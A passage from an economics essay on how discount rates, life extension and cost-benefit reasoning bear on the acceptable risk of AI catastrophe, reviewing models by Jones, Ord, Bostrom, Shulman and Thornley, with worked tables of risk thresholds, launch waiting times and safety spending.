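Epstein–Zin preferences also have flaws when death is possible. Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* that finance researchers usually set risk aversion above 1 and simplify the formula in a way that makes death better than any life. Setting θ and κ both below 1, or θ above 1 and κ below 1, avoids this, but the second combination gives every plan a value of zero at realistic death rates. This is less of a worry for humanity as a whole. With a θ of 1.5, a κ of 0.57, a ρ of 3% and 1.75% growth, it happens only if the yearly hazard is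 above about 3%.

A harder problem is that Córdoba and Ripoll's estimates come from risks to individuals. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may fear extinction more than their own deaths, because families can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for extinction. If that greater fear raises κ to 1 or above, the planner accepts no risk of extinction, whatever growth AI offers.

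## When the discount rate cancels out or changes the sign of the answer

How much the discount rate matters depends on when a decision's costs and benefits occur. The hypothetical $1 billion programme costs money now and protects the whole future, so its benefit-cost ratio changes greatly with the net discount rate. But when a society accepts some risk of extinction in return for a permanent gain, the possible loss and the possible gain are both shares of the same future, so a higher discount rate may shrink them by the same proportion.

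### Running a dangerous AI for a few years

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) describes a planner who decides how long to run a powerful AI system. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries a probability h of killing everyone. Once the planner switches the system off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. Jones treats all the growth and risk as happening at once.

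1. With N people, each enjoying welfare u(c) for ever, the future is worth u(c) × N/ρ.
2. One more year destroys that future with probability h, an expected loss of h × u(c) × N/ρ.
3. The same year adds g × c to everyone's consumption. If u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit, the gain is g × c × u′(c) × N/ρ.
4. N/ρ appears on both sides and cancels, so the planner continues as long as h × u(c) is less than g × c × u′(c).

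Running the AI is worth the risk as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below g/h, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of catastrophe. That value is about 6 in the United States today. If growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%, g/h is 10, so the AI is worth starting. Its first year carries a 1% risk of losing the future and adds 1.67% to the future's value. A planner who values the future at 20 present years loses 0.2 years in expectation and gains 0.33. A planner who values it at 1,000 present years loses 10 and gains 16.7, so the decision is the same.

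People value their lives more highly as they get richer, so the planner eventually stops. The table gives the results from Jones's 2023 draft.

| Curvature θ | Consumption at the stopping point, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With θ at 1, a year of life is worth 6 + log c years of consumption, so log c has to rise by 4 for that value to reach 10. With θ at 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only 11/7. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/h is 5, and the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of θ. The answer therefore depends heavily on θ and the yearly risk, but not on ρ.

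Spreading the growth and the risk over the years of use doesn't change the stopping rule, because the welfare people enjoy during one more year exactly makes up for delaying everything after it by a year.

### Ord's general rule

The disappearance of ρ surprised Ord, whose *Robust longterm comparisons* shows that it happens much more widely. Let the value of the future be

> V = ∫ u(t) × n(t) × d(t) × S(t) dt

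where u(t) is welfare per person in year t, n(t) the number of people, d(t) the weight on that year's welfare, and S(t) the chance that civilisation lasts until then. Suppose a risky technology multiplies welfare per person by k at every date and changes nothing else. The constant k comes outside the integral, so success is worth k × V. If failure means extinction, which is worth zero, the gamble is worth taking when

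> probability of survival × k × V > V, or probability of survival > 1/k

The other three functions can have any shape. The weight on later welfare can fall quickly, slowly or unevenly, and population can grow or shrink. The rule also holds for someone who cares about average welfare at each date instead of the total, which means setting n(t) to 1. It holds for an infinite future too, because the running totals with and without the technology have a ratio of exactly k at every date.

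A technology that makes life twice as good therefore justifies a risk of up to 50%, and one that makes it ten times as good justifies up to 90%. Ord finds the second figure disconcerting but points out that a risk worth taking is not always the smallest one available. Someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but has no reason to if a nearby shop sells it for a dollar. People who worry about AI mostly want it developed more slowly and carefully, rather than never built.

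How long to wait does depend on discounting. For example, an AI might double welfare for ever but have a 10% chance of causing extinction if people launch it today. A planner with a ρ of 0.1% would wait ten years if that cut the risk by at least 0.4 percentage points. At a ρ of 1%, the cut would have to be at least 4.2 points. Above about 2.2%, even eliminating the risk would not justify the wait. If the only alternative were never to launch, all these planners would accept a risk of up to 50%.

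Ord's rule also moves much of the disagreement to k, which is no easier to measure than ρ. In Jones's example, welfare is 6 today and cannot exceed 7 when θ is 2. Wealth alone can therefore multiply welfare by at most 7/6, which justifies a risk of up to 14%. When θ is 1, a 55-fold rise in consumption lifts welfare from 6 to 10 and justifies a risk of up to 40%.

### Gains that come early and gains that come late

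Few technologies would make every year better by the same proportion. Patient planners accept less risk than impatient ones if the gain is largest in the near future, and more if it is largest in the distant future. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction for three kinds of gain, assuming no population growth.

| What safe AI does | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
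| Raises welfare by a quarter at every date | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Ends a background hazard of 0.1% a year | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| Brings unlimited wealth at once, when consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year (θ = 2) | 0.7% | 5% | 10% |

Ending the background hazard hardly affects the next decade, but it greatly improves the chance that anyone will be alive in 2,000 years. Unlimited wealth, by contrast, would raise welfare by 17% today but by only 2% in a century, because ordinary growth would already have made people very rich.

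The discount rate ρ also stops cancelling out in Jones's simple model if consumption grows without AI, rather than staying constant as the model assumes. Suppose it grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, with θ still at 1 and the same 10% growth and 1% risk from AI. The planner then runs the AI for 16 years if ρ is 5%, for ten years if it is 2%, and never if it is 1% or less. Under the original assumption, the planner would run it for 40 years at any of these discount rates. Growiec and Prettner also compare AI with a future in which growth continues, which is why ρ affects the risks their planner accepts.

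A catastrophe may also leave a future that is worth something. A commenter on Ord's essay expects most of the danger from AI to come from AI systems, or a small group of people, taking control rather than from extinction. If the future after a takeover were always worth a fifth as much as the future without AI, the acceptable risk for a doubling of welfare would rise from 50% to 56%, and discounting would still cancel. If the future after a takeover were worse than no future at all, the acceptable risk would fall below 50%.

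The discount rate doesn't cancel out if the harm comes slowly. If people lived normally for 50 years after a takeover and then died out, a planner with a ρ of 3% would value those 50 years at 78% of an endless future, so the acceptable risk for a doubling of welfare would be 82%. At a ρ of 0.1%, those years would be worth only 5%, and the acceptable risk would be 51%.

The commenter adds that AI could make the population enormous within a few years by powering digital minds with most of the sun's energy. In that case the choice about AI would change n(t) as well as u(t), and k would vary from year to year.

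### When AI also lengthens lives

In a richer model by Jones, more patience can make a planner either more cautious or much less cautious. AI in this model carries a single immediate risk of extinction. If it goes well, it produces a singularity, meaning infinite consumption straight away. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Births are a fixed share of the population.

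The net discount rate is ρ plus the death rate minus the birth rate, because deaths reduce and births increase the number of people who enjoy later years. With θ at 2 and a net rate of d, the future is worth 7/d − 1/(d + 0.02) per person alive today without AI, and 7/d with a safe singularity. The table compares two net rates.

| Effect of AI on deaths | Risk accepted if the net rate without AI is 2% | Risk accepted if it is 0.55% |
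|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Halves the death rate, to 0.5% a year | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI does not affect deaths, lowering the net rate from 2% to 0.55% makes the planner more cautious, as with the unlimited wealth above. This is because AI adds a smaller share to the value of the future. At 2%, the future is worth 325 without AI and 350 with a safe singularity, a gain of about 8%. At 0.55%, the values are 1,233 and 1,273, a gain of about 3%.

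If AI also halves the death rate, the net rate falls by half a percentage point. A fall from 2% to 1.5% raises the value of a safe singularity from 350 to 467, while a fall from 0.55% to 0.05% raises it from 1,273 to 14,000, more than 11 times the value without AI. The effect of discounting on the accepted risk also reverses at θ = 3. When the net rate before any change in the death rate is 0.55% instead of 2%, the accepted risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 27% to 91% if it does.

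The direction of this result is more reliable than the 91%, which comes from a net rate very close to zero. Lowering ρ by another 0.04 percentage points would raise the accepted risk to 98%. Lowering it by 0.05 instead would make the future with AI infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. This divergence occurs when growth catches up with discounting, and here the growth is in population. If ρ were 1%, the example would need births of 1.45% a year, and after AI the population would grow 13,000-fold every thousand years.

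Jones tests whether the result depends on such growth by imagining a world that lasts 10,000 years, with a million births a year and no discounting. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the steady population from 100 million to 200 million. With welfare per person near its ceiling, the acceptable risk then approaches 50%, still far higher than wealth alone would justify. However, this figure depends on adding up everyone's welfare. In this model, longer lives are beneficial only because they enlarge the population, so a planner who cared only about average welfare at each date would see no benefit in them.

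In the model, a 10% chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view would lead to more caution. He adds that even when the risk is low enough to accept, it may be better to wait and reduce it further.

### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers how long to wait before launching AI far more capable than people. The paper counts only the interests of people already alive, so discounting applies to their own later years, not to later generations. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which means a death rate of 2.5% a year. A successful launch would lower the death rate to about 0.07%, that of healthy 20-year-olds, and people could then expect to live another 1,400 years.

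If the only choice is to launch now or never, and nobody discounts, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. This is Ord's rule with a k of 35, the ratio of a 1,400-year life expectancy to a 40-year one. The discount rate does not cancel out, because the extra years come late. At a ρ of 3%, the longer life is worth only 1.8 times the shorter one, and the risk limit falls to 44%. Even if people could live for a billion years, the limit would rise only to 45%.

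In the timing model, safety research reduces the risk each year, so waiting makes a launch safer. But some people die while they wait, and the survivors get the benefits later. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the death rates before and after a launch, s the rate at which the risk from AI declines, and f the quality of life now as a share of its quality afterwards. Rearranging the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

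> p* = [μ₀ − f × μ₁ + (1 − f) × ρ] / (μ₀ + ρ + s)

If AI only lengthens life, f is 1 and ρ drops out of the top line. A higher ρ then lowers p*, so the planner waits for a safer system. If AI also makes life much better, f is close to zero and ρ appears almost in full in both lines. A higher ρ then raises p*, because an impatient planner dislikes putting off the better life. The table gives the best waiting time when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

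| Life after a successful launch | ρ = 0% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, but no better | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Longer and twice as good | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| Longer and ten times as good | 9.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

With a discount rate ρ of 5%, a planner who expects only a longer life launches once the risk falls to 13%, while one who expects life to be twice as good launches at 28%.

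How much life must improve to reverse the effect depends on how fast safety improves. Discounting hastens the launch if the quality of life afterwards is more than 1 + (μ₀ − μ₁)/s times today's. Life must become 1.23 times as good if the risk falls by 10% a year, 3.4 times as good if it falls by 1%, and 25 times as good if it falls by 0.1%. The threshold rises because slow safety research makes the wait so long that a planner with a high ρ cares mostly about the years before the launch, and would rather keep those years safe.

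The appendix tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the effect of the discount rate depends on the starting risk and how fast it falls. With an 80% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, and life twice as good afterwards, the best wait before launching superintelligence rises from 22 years at a discount rate (ρ) of 1.5% to 27 years at 3% and 31 years at 5%. With a 50% starting risk that halves every year, the discount rate hardly matters. The best wait is about four years at every rate if life afterwards is longer but no better, and between 3.0 and 3.5 years if it is also twice as good.

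Discounting matters most when safety hardly improves. If the starting risk is 80% and falls by 0.1% a year, and AI would make life longer but not better, the planner launches at once at a discount rate ρ of zero but waits 300 years at 1.5%, 612 years at 3% and 917 years at 5%. Hardly anyone now alive would survive even the shortest of these waits, so for them the delays effectively amount to never taking the risk.

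Other changes to the model have smaller effects. People may value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Allowing for this lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years in the case with a ρ of 3% and life twice as good. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it. The paper therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years.

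A medical breakthrough without AI would change the role of discounting again. In one scenario, the risk is 80% when the system becomes available and falls quickly at first, then by 5% and later 2% a year. With ordinary death rates and a ρ of 3%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If medicine had already cut death rates to 0.07%, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 years at a ρ of 1.5%. When few people die while waiting, the main reason to hurry is impatience for a better life, so a lower ρ makes the best pause longer.

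### Objections to Bostrom's model

One commenter recalculated the waiting times without discounting and found a mistake. With a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, but its own formula gives 31.4.

Another commenter suspects that the planner would never launch. If the recommended delay is three years today, it might still be three years when people run the model again next year. This doesn't happen with a constant ρ, because p* stays the same while the risk keeps falling towards it. But Bostrom describes a similar problem for people who discount the next few moments very steeply. Each time the launch date arrived, they would prefer to wait a little longer, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

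Others object that the paper neglects ways to live longer that don't depend on advanced AI. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a much longer wait, but never estimates how likely they are without advanced AI. The main tables also leave out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom replies that progress in either field would be a good way to reduce the harm of waiting, although few people have ever signed up for cryonics.

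Several critics object to what the model counts. Jan Kulveit writes in the comments that people want their children to live happily and the world not to end, and that a sum of healthy years doesn't capture either wish. Bostrom replies that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that the analysis covers one of several moral views that might deserve weight.

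In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom says this answer lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still promoting it. He is also shocked that the paper does not discuss consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched such a system. Here he is objecting to the idea that a calculation of other people's life expectancy could justify taking the risk for them, rather than to the arithmetic.

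Like Jones, Bostrom treats a chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people. One commenter points out that the 97% limit would therefore justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The commenter thinks most people would find this horrifying, and that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse, because 3% of humanity could repopulate the world. Bostrom replies that the limit is only a test of whether life expectancy rises, not of whether a risk is acceptable, and that there may be other reasons to object to a lottery that kills people.

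The commenter who found the mistake also tested what happens if people care a little about later generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year and no discounting, the best wait in the model is eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone born later, they would wait 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and they could still expect to live more than 1,000 years.

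## Cases that count only people alive today

Some expected-value cases count only people alive today. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion of them would be a terrible loss even if nobody would have been born after them, and the loss is finite because they would otherwise live only a few more decades. The table compares 40 more years of life with an endless future, assuming constant welfare and population. The last column applies the 40-year figure to the hypothetical $1 billion programme, which cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million.

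| Discount rate | 40 more years, in present years | Endless future, in present years | Programme's benefit-cost ratio over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | infinite | 0.40 |
| 0.1% | 39 | 1,000 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 3% | 23 | 33 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 0.17 |

Raising the rate from 0.1% to 5% divides the value of the endless future by 50, but the value of the 40 years by only 2.3. The programme fails at every rate. But if a year of life were worth three times yearly output per person, roughly what Jones's American figures imply, the ratio would be about 1.2 at the two lowest rates, just under 1 at 1%, and about 0.5 at 5%. The programme would then pass only at rates below about 1%.

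Growth also matters less. In the earlier example with θ at 0.7, ρ + m at 1% and no constant ū, the endless future is worth 250 present years if consumption grows by 2% a year, and its value is infinite at 4%. Over 40 years, the future is worth 37 present years at 2% growth, 42 at 4% and only 294 at 30%.

The date of the catastrophe matters more. If it comes in 20 years, people who would otherwise live another 40 years lose only 20. The horizon is short only if lifespans stay about as long as they are now. In Bostrom's timing model, which also counts only living people, safe AI lets them live for another 1,400 years, so discounting becomes important again.

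### How economists value a life

To put a monetary value on these years, governments use the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers can estimate what people would pay by asking them, which is more common in Europe, or by observing their choices. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that workers earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

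People who accept higher wages for riskier jobs already consider how much they care about their later years, so the value of life estimated from those wages includes their own discounting. For someone with 40 years left who values their life at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000 without discounting, $429,000 at a 3% discount rate, and $578,000 at 5%. We cannot tell from wage data alone which rate people use.

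### Jones's spending model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much of its output a society should spend on making AI safer if people care only about themselves. Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of around 0.3% and gave up about 4% of output, but grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

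In the model, people divide their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. After some years they face a single risk of extinction, δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If L is the value of the life they have left after that date and β discounts it for the wait, they maximise:

> u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × L

The best choice satisfies the first-order condition:

> u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × L

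The left side is the welfare lost by giving up one more unit of consumption, and the right side is the welfare gained from the extra safety. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes:

> s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of the average American's consumption of $56,000 a year. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of 0.01, which Jones considers a low estimate, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

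The full calculation uses these baseline assumptions:

- The risk is 1% without any spending, and it arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of it.
- Spending one full year's output would remove half of that removable part, so the risk would fall from 1% to 0.75%.
- A 40-year-old will have 30 of their 40 remaining years left when the danger arrives, so L is $7.5 million. Jones discounts it by 1% a year for the wait.
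- The curvature of utility, θ, is 2.

If people spend a share s of output in each of the ten years, the remaining risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s). The best share is 15.8%, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of output | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
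| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
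| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| As many future people count as are alive now | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending falls if safety work is much less effective than in the baseline, because the money buys too little risk reduction. It also falls if the work is much more effective, because a smaller budget is enough.

Jones also ran ten million simulations that drew the assumptions at random, with the starting risk anywhere from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share to spend averaged 8.1%. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in another 65.1%, so it was rarely above zero but below 1%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best share was zero in only 12.8% of the runs.

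### A missing factor of ten

These shares are too high because the spending lasts ten years, but the expression Jones maximises counts only one year of lost consumption. Spending a full year's output would cost each American about $85,000 and lower their chance of dying by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. That trade is not worth making, yet the baseline plan spends more than a year and a half's output in total.

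If each of the ten years counts in full, the best share of output to spend in the baseline is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the starting risk is above about 2.4%. The best share is 8.3% at a starting risk of 5% and 15.8% at 10%, so the published baseline result is correct for a risk ten times the baseline's. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates can still support very large budgets.

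The formula also limits how much the first dollars can achieve. Under the baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about one in eight million, close to the invented programme's one in ten million. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the invented programme's cut in risk is worth $340 million to them, about a third of its cost. Greaves and MacAskill assume the same money would cut the risk by one in 100,000, which would be worth $34 billion.

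In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of output, or $100 billion, is straightforward to justify. That spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least one in 34,000. Jones's formula gives a reduction of about one in 83,000, but modestly more favorable assumptions would be enough. The claim that the United States spends too little is therefore much better supported than the 15.8% figure.

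### Where discounting enters the model

Jones's calculation explicitly discounts only for the wait, at 1% a year, but the value of a life also depends on a discount rate. The next table recalculates the best share with a starting risk of 10%, counting the cost of all ten years and discounting it at the same rate as the benefits. One column holds the value of a life at $10 million, which is what the wage data measure, and the other holds the value of a year of life at $250,000.

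| Discount rate | Best share if a life is worth $10 million | Best share if a year of life is worth $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 17% | 15% |
| 3% | 17% | 11% |
| 5% | 16% | 7% |

The discount rate hardly matters when the value of a life is fixed. A higher rate gives less weight to the years after the danger, but each year must then be worth more for the total to equal the observed $10 million. The rate matters more when an analyst starts from a value per year, as many health economists do. Even then, the share varies by a factor of about 2.5, far less than the value of an endless future does.

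Discounting also enters through the weight on future generations, which Jones chooses directly instead of deriving from a discount rate. In the last row of the table of variations, Jones counts one future person for every person alive and values a whole life at $20 million, or 80 years at $250,000 a year. This is equivalent to adding 80 years of humanity at its present size. Jones calls this a limited degree of altruism.

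Counting only people alive today implies a discount rate that can be calculated. If population and welfare are steady and the net discount rate is d, the future after the danger is worth 1/d years per person. People alive today account for the first 30 years, which leaves e^(−30d)/d for everyone born later. The table adds this later value to Jones's baseline, with a starting risk of 1%.

| Net discount rate | Years that belong to later generations | Best share by Jones's formula | Best share if all ten years' costs count |
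|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 17.3% | 0% |
| 3% | 14 | 19.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 27 | 22.7% | 0% |
| 1% | 74 | 28.9% | 4.3% |
| 0.94% (Jones's choice) | 80 | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.5% | 172 | 35.6% | 11.6% |
| 0.1% | 970 | 50.9% | 28.5% |

Jones's choice corresponds to a net discount rate of slightly less than 1%, close to the rate of pure time preference that many economists use by default. At Stern's 0.1%, the weight would be 12 times as large. When all the costs are included, a 1% risk justifies some spending only if the net rate is below about 1.5%, so once later generations count, whether spending is justified again depends on the discount rate.

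### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes than governments do. Their chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

One such case takes its risk estimates from Ord, who puts the chance of disaster over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade. On these estimates, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

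The proposed measures include vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. The calculation has five steps:

1. The whole package costs less than $400 billion over a decade.
2. It lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the package saves at least 181,500 of the 330 million Americans in expectation.
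4. At $7 million each, the lowest official value, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If all the costs come at the start and all the benefits ten years later, discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost at any discount rate below about 12%, including 7%, the highest rate that American agencies then had to use. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to people already alive, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. Assuming that cut, the main official value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the package's benefit is more than 20 times its cost.

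The margin is smaller under another common method, which values a year of healthy life directly. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version is worth $412 billion, only slightly more than it costs. At $50,000 it would be worth half that, which is less than the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 threshold has not kept up with inflation and that many of the individual measures would pass it anyway.

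At most $10 billion of the costs they list is for AI, and most of the rest is for pandemics, so their case for the package is not mainly a case for AI safety. On the cautious assumptions, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000, or one in 650,000 per $1 billion. The reduction needed per $1 billion is about 15 times what the invented programme achieves, but less than a sixth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume.

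### How much longtermism would add

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. They give two reasons:

- **The best measures pass both tests.** AI safety research and disease monitoring protect people alive now as well as the long-term future.
- **Each measure leaves less for the next one to do.** Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of then destroying civilisation, a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a point. If monitoring has already halved the second chance, safer research removes only a quarter of a point.

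The main exception is what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. These would save few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments should fund them to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for the sake of later generations. If each American contributed $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion a year.

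Jones's formula allows a rough test of the claim. With a starting risk of 10%, people who count only themselves spend 15.8% of output and lower the risk by 3.3 percentage points. If they also count later generations, at a net rate of 0.1%, they spend 50.9% and lower it by 4.9 points. The self-interested policy therefore achieves about two-thirds of the reduction for less than a third of the money. But with a starting risk of 1%, it achieves nothing, while people who also count later generations spend 28.5% of output and remove most of the risk that spending can remove.

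The claim is plausible when the danger is large or the early measures are cheap, and fails otherwise. It matters more for expensive steps, such as giving up profitable technologies for decades, than for research budgets. At a rate of 0.1%, an endless future is worth about 25 times as much as 40 years of life, so a planner who counts it would accept costs about 25 times as high for the same cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason to avoid the longtermist argument in politics, because voters would reject such sacrifices.

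### Comparison with global health

A charity with a fixed budget needs a lower price per life than a government does. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis 2018) estimated the price for extinction risks in general. If everyone died tomorrow, the average person would lose 32.5 years. Lewis assumed a 1% risk of extinction spread evenly over the century, and that $1 billion would cut a single year's share of that risk by a hundredth. This would save about 330,000 expected years of life at about $3,000 each, although the average across Lewis's simulations was $9,200. He concluded that this compares well with health spending in rich countries but badly with the best global health programmes. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or less than $100 per year of life if the person lives another 50 years.

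A commenter under the essay reached the opposite conclusion for AI by assuming a 10% risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. The next table compares these and other assumptions on the same scale, counting only the lives of people alive now and treating all their deaths as equal.

| Source of the assumption | Cut in risk per $1 billion | Cost per life saved |
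|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Lewis's essay | 1 in 1,000 | $125 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | 1 in 400,000 | $80,000 |
| Lewis | about 1 in 800,000 | about $100,000 |
| The invented programme | 1 in 10 million | $1.25 million |
| Bednets | none | $4,000 |

Every cost in the table is below the $10 million that American agencies would pay to save a life, but only the one in the first row is below the cost of saving a life with bednets. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety costs about three times as much per life saved as bednets when only present lives count, whereas it was 4,000 times more cost-effective with 10^14 future lives. If the AI risk were 1% instead of their cautious 0.1%, AI safety would cost $1,250 per life saved, less than bednets.

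The table slightly overstates the case for AI safety relative to bednets. Bednets mostly save young children, who have more years left to live than the average person, and some people alive today will die of other causes before an AI catastrophe could happen.

### How reliable the inputs are

The costs per life in the table vary by a factor of 10,000, while the choice of discount rate changes the value of 40 years by a factor of just over two. Nearly all the disagreement therefore comes from the effect of spending, which every source guesses. Shulman and Thornley defend their estimate of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like this one and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000. This makes the estimate easier to understand but adds no evidence for it.

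Extra spending could even increase AI risk. A commenter on the forum essay *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) points out that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it, and worries about what a sudden $100 billion a year would do. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that extra spending can only lower the risk.

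The size of the risk is uncertain too. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* quotes critics who say the survey of AI researchers framed its questions from the point of view of people already worried about extinction. Lashkari, an economist, also notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect how fast companies develop AI. Their cost would then include lost growth as well as direct spending.

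Valuing extinction as the sum of individual deaths is a further assumption. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier tests it against government spending. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on defence against asteroids over about a decade, and that this lowered the chance of an impact killing the whole population in the following ten years by 12 in a million. For 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones uses.

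Low spending is weak evidence that people value their survival so little. Chevalier suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that countries may leave the expense to others because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Both problems are probably worse for AI. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past events, as they can for asteroid impacts, and a country that holds back on AI may lose business to one that does not.

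## What to do when the rates themselves are uncertain

An analyst who is unsure of the net discount rate can give each possible rate a probability and average the resulting values of the future. The lowest rate then tends to dominate the average, even if it is very unlikely. The table uses three rates, where V is again the value of the future in present years.

| Net rate | Probability | V at that rate | Contribution to the average |
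|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 49% | 100 | 49 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| All three | 100% | | 159 |

The least likely case supplies 63% of the total. It might describe a world that gets through its present dangers and then stays fairly safe. Averaging the rates first would give 2.99% and a V of only 33. The hypothetical $1 billion programme, which cuts the risk of extinction by one in ten million, has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6 if the analyst averages V across the cases and 0.33 if the analyst averages the rates first.

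For hazard rates, the first method is correct because the expected length of humanity's future is the average of the possible lengths, which is longer than the length at the average hazard. It is less obvious whether the same holds for the return on capital or for pure time preference (ρ).

The average can also be infinite when every possible rate is above zero. If the net rate is equally likely to be anywhere between some lower limit and 5%, the average of V grows without bound as that limit approaches zero. How fast it grows depends on whether people get richer.

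| Lowest possible net rate | Average V with steady welfare | Average V with 2% growth and θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 147 |
| 0.01% | 125 | 790 |
| 0.0001% | 216 | 67,000 |

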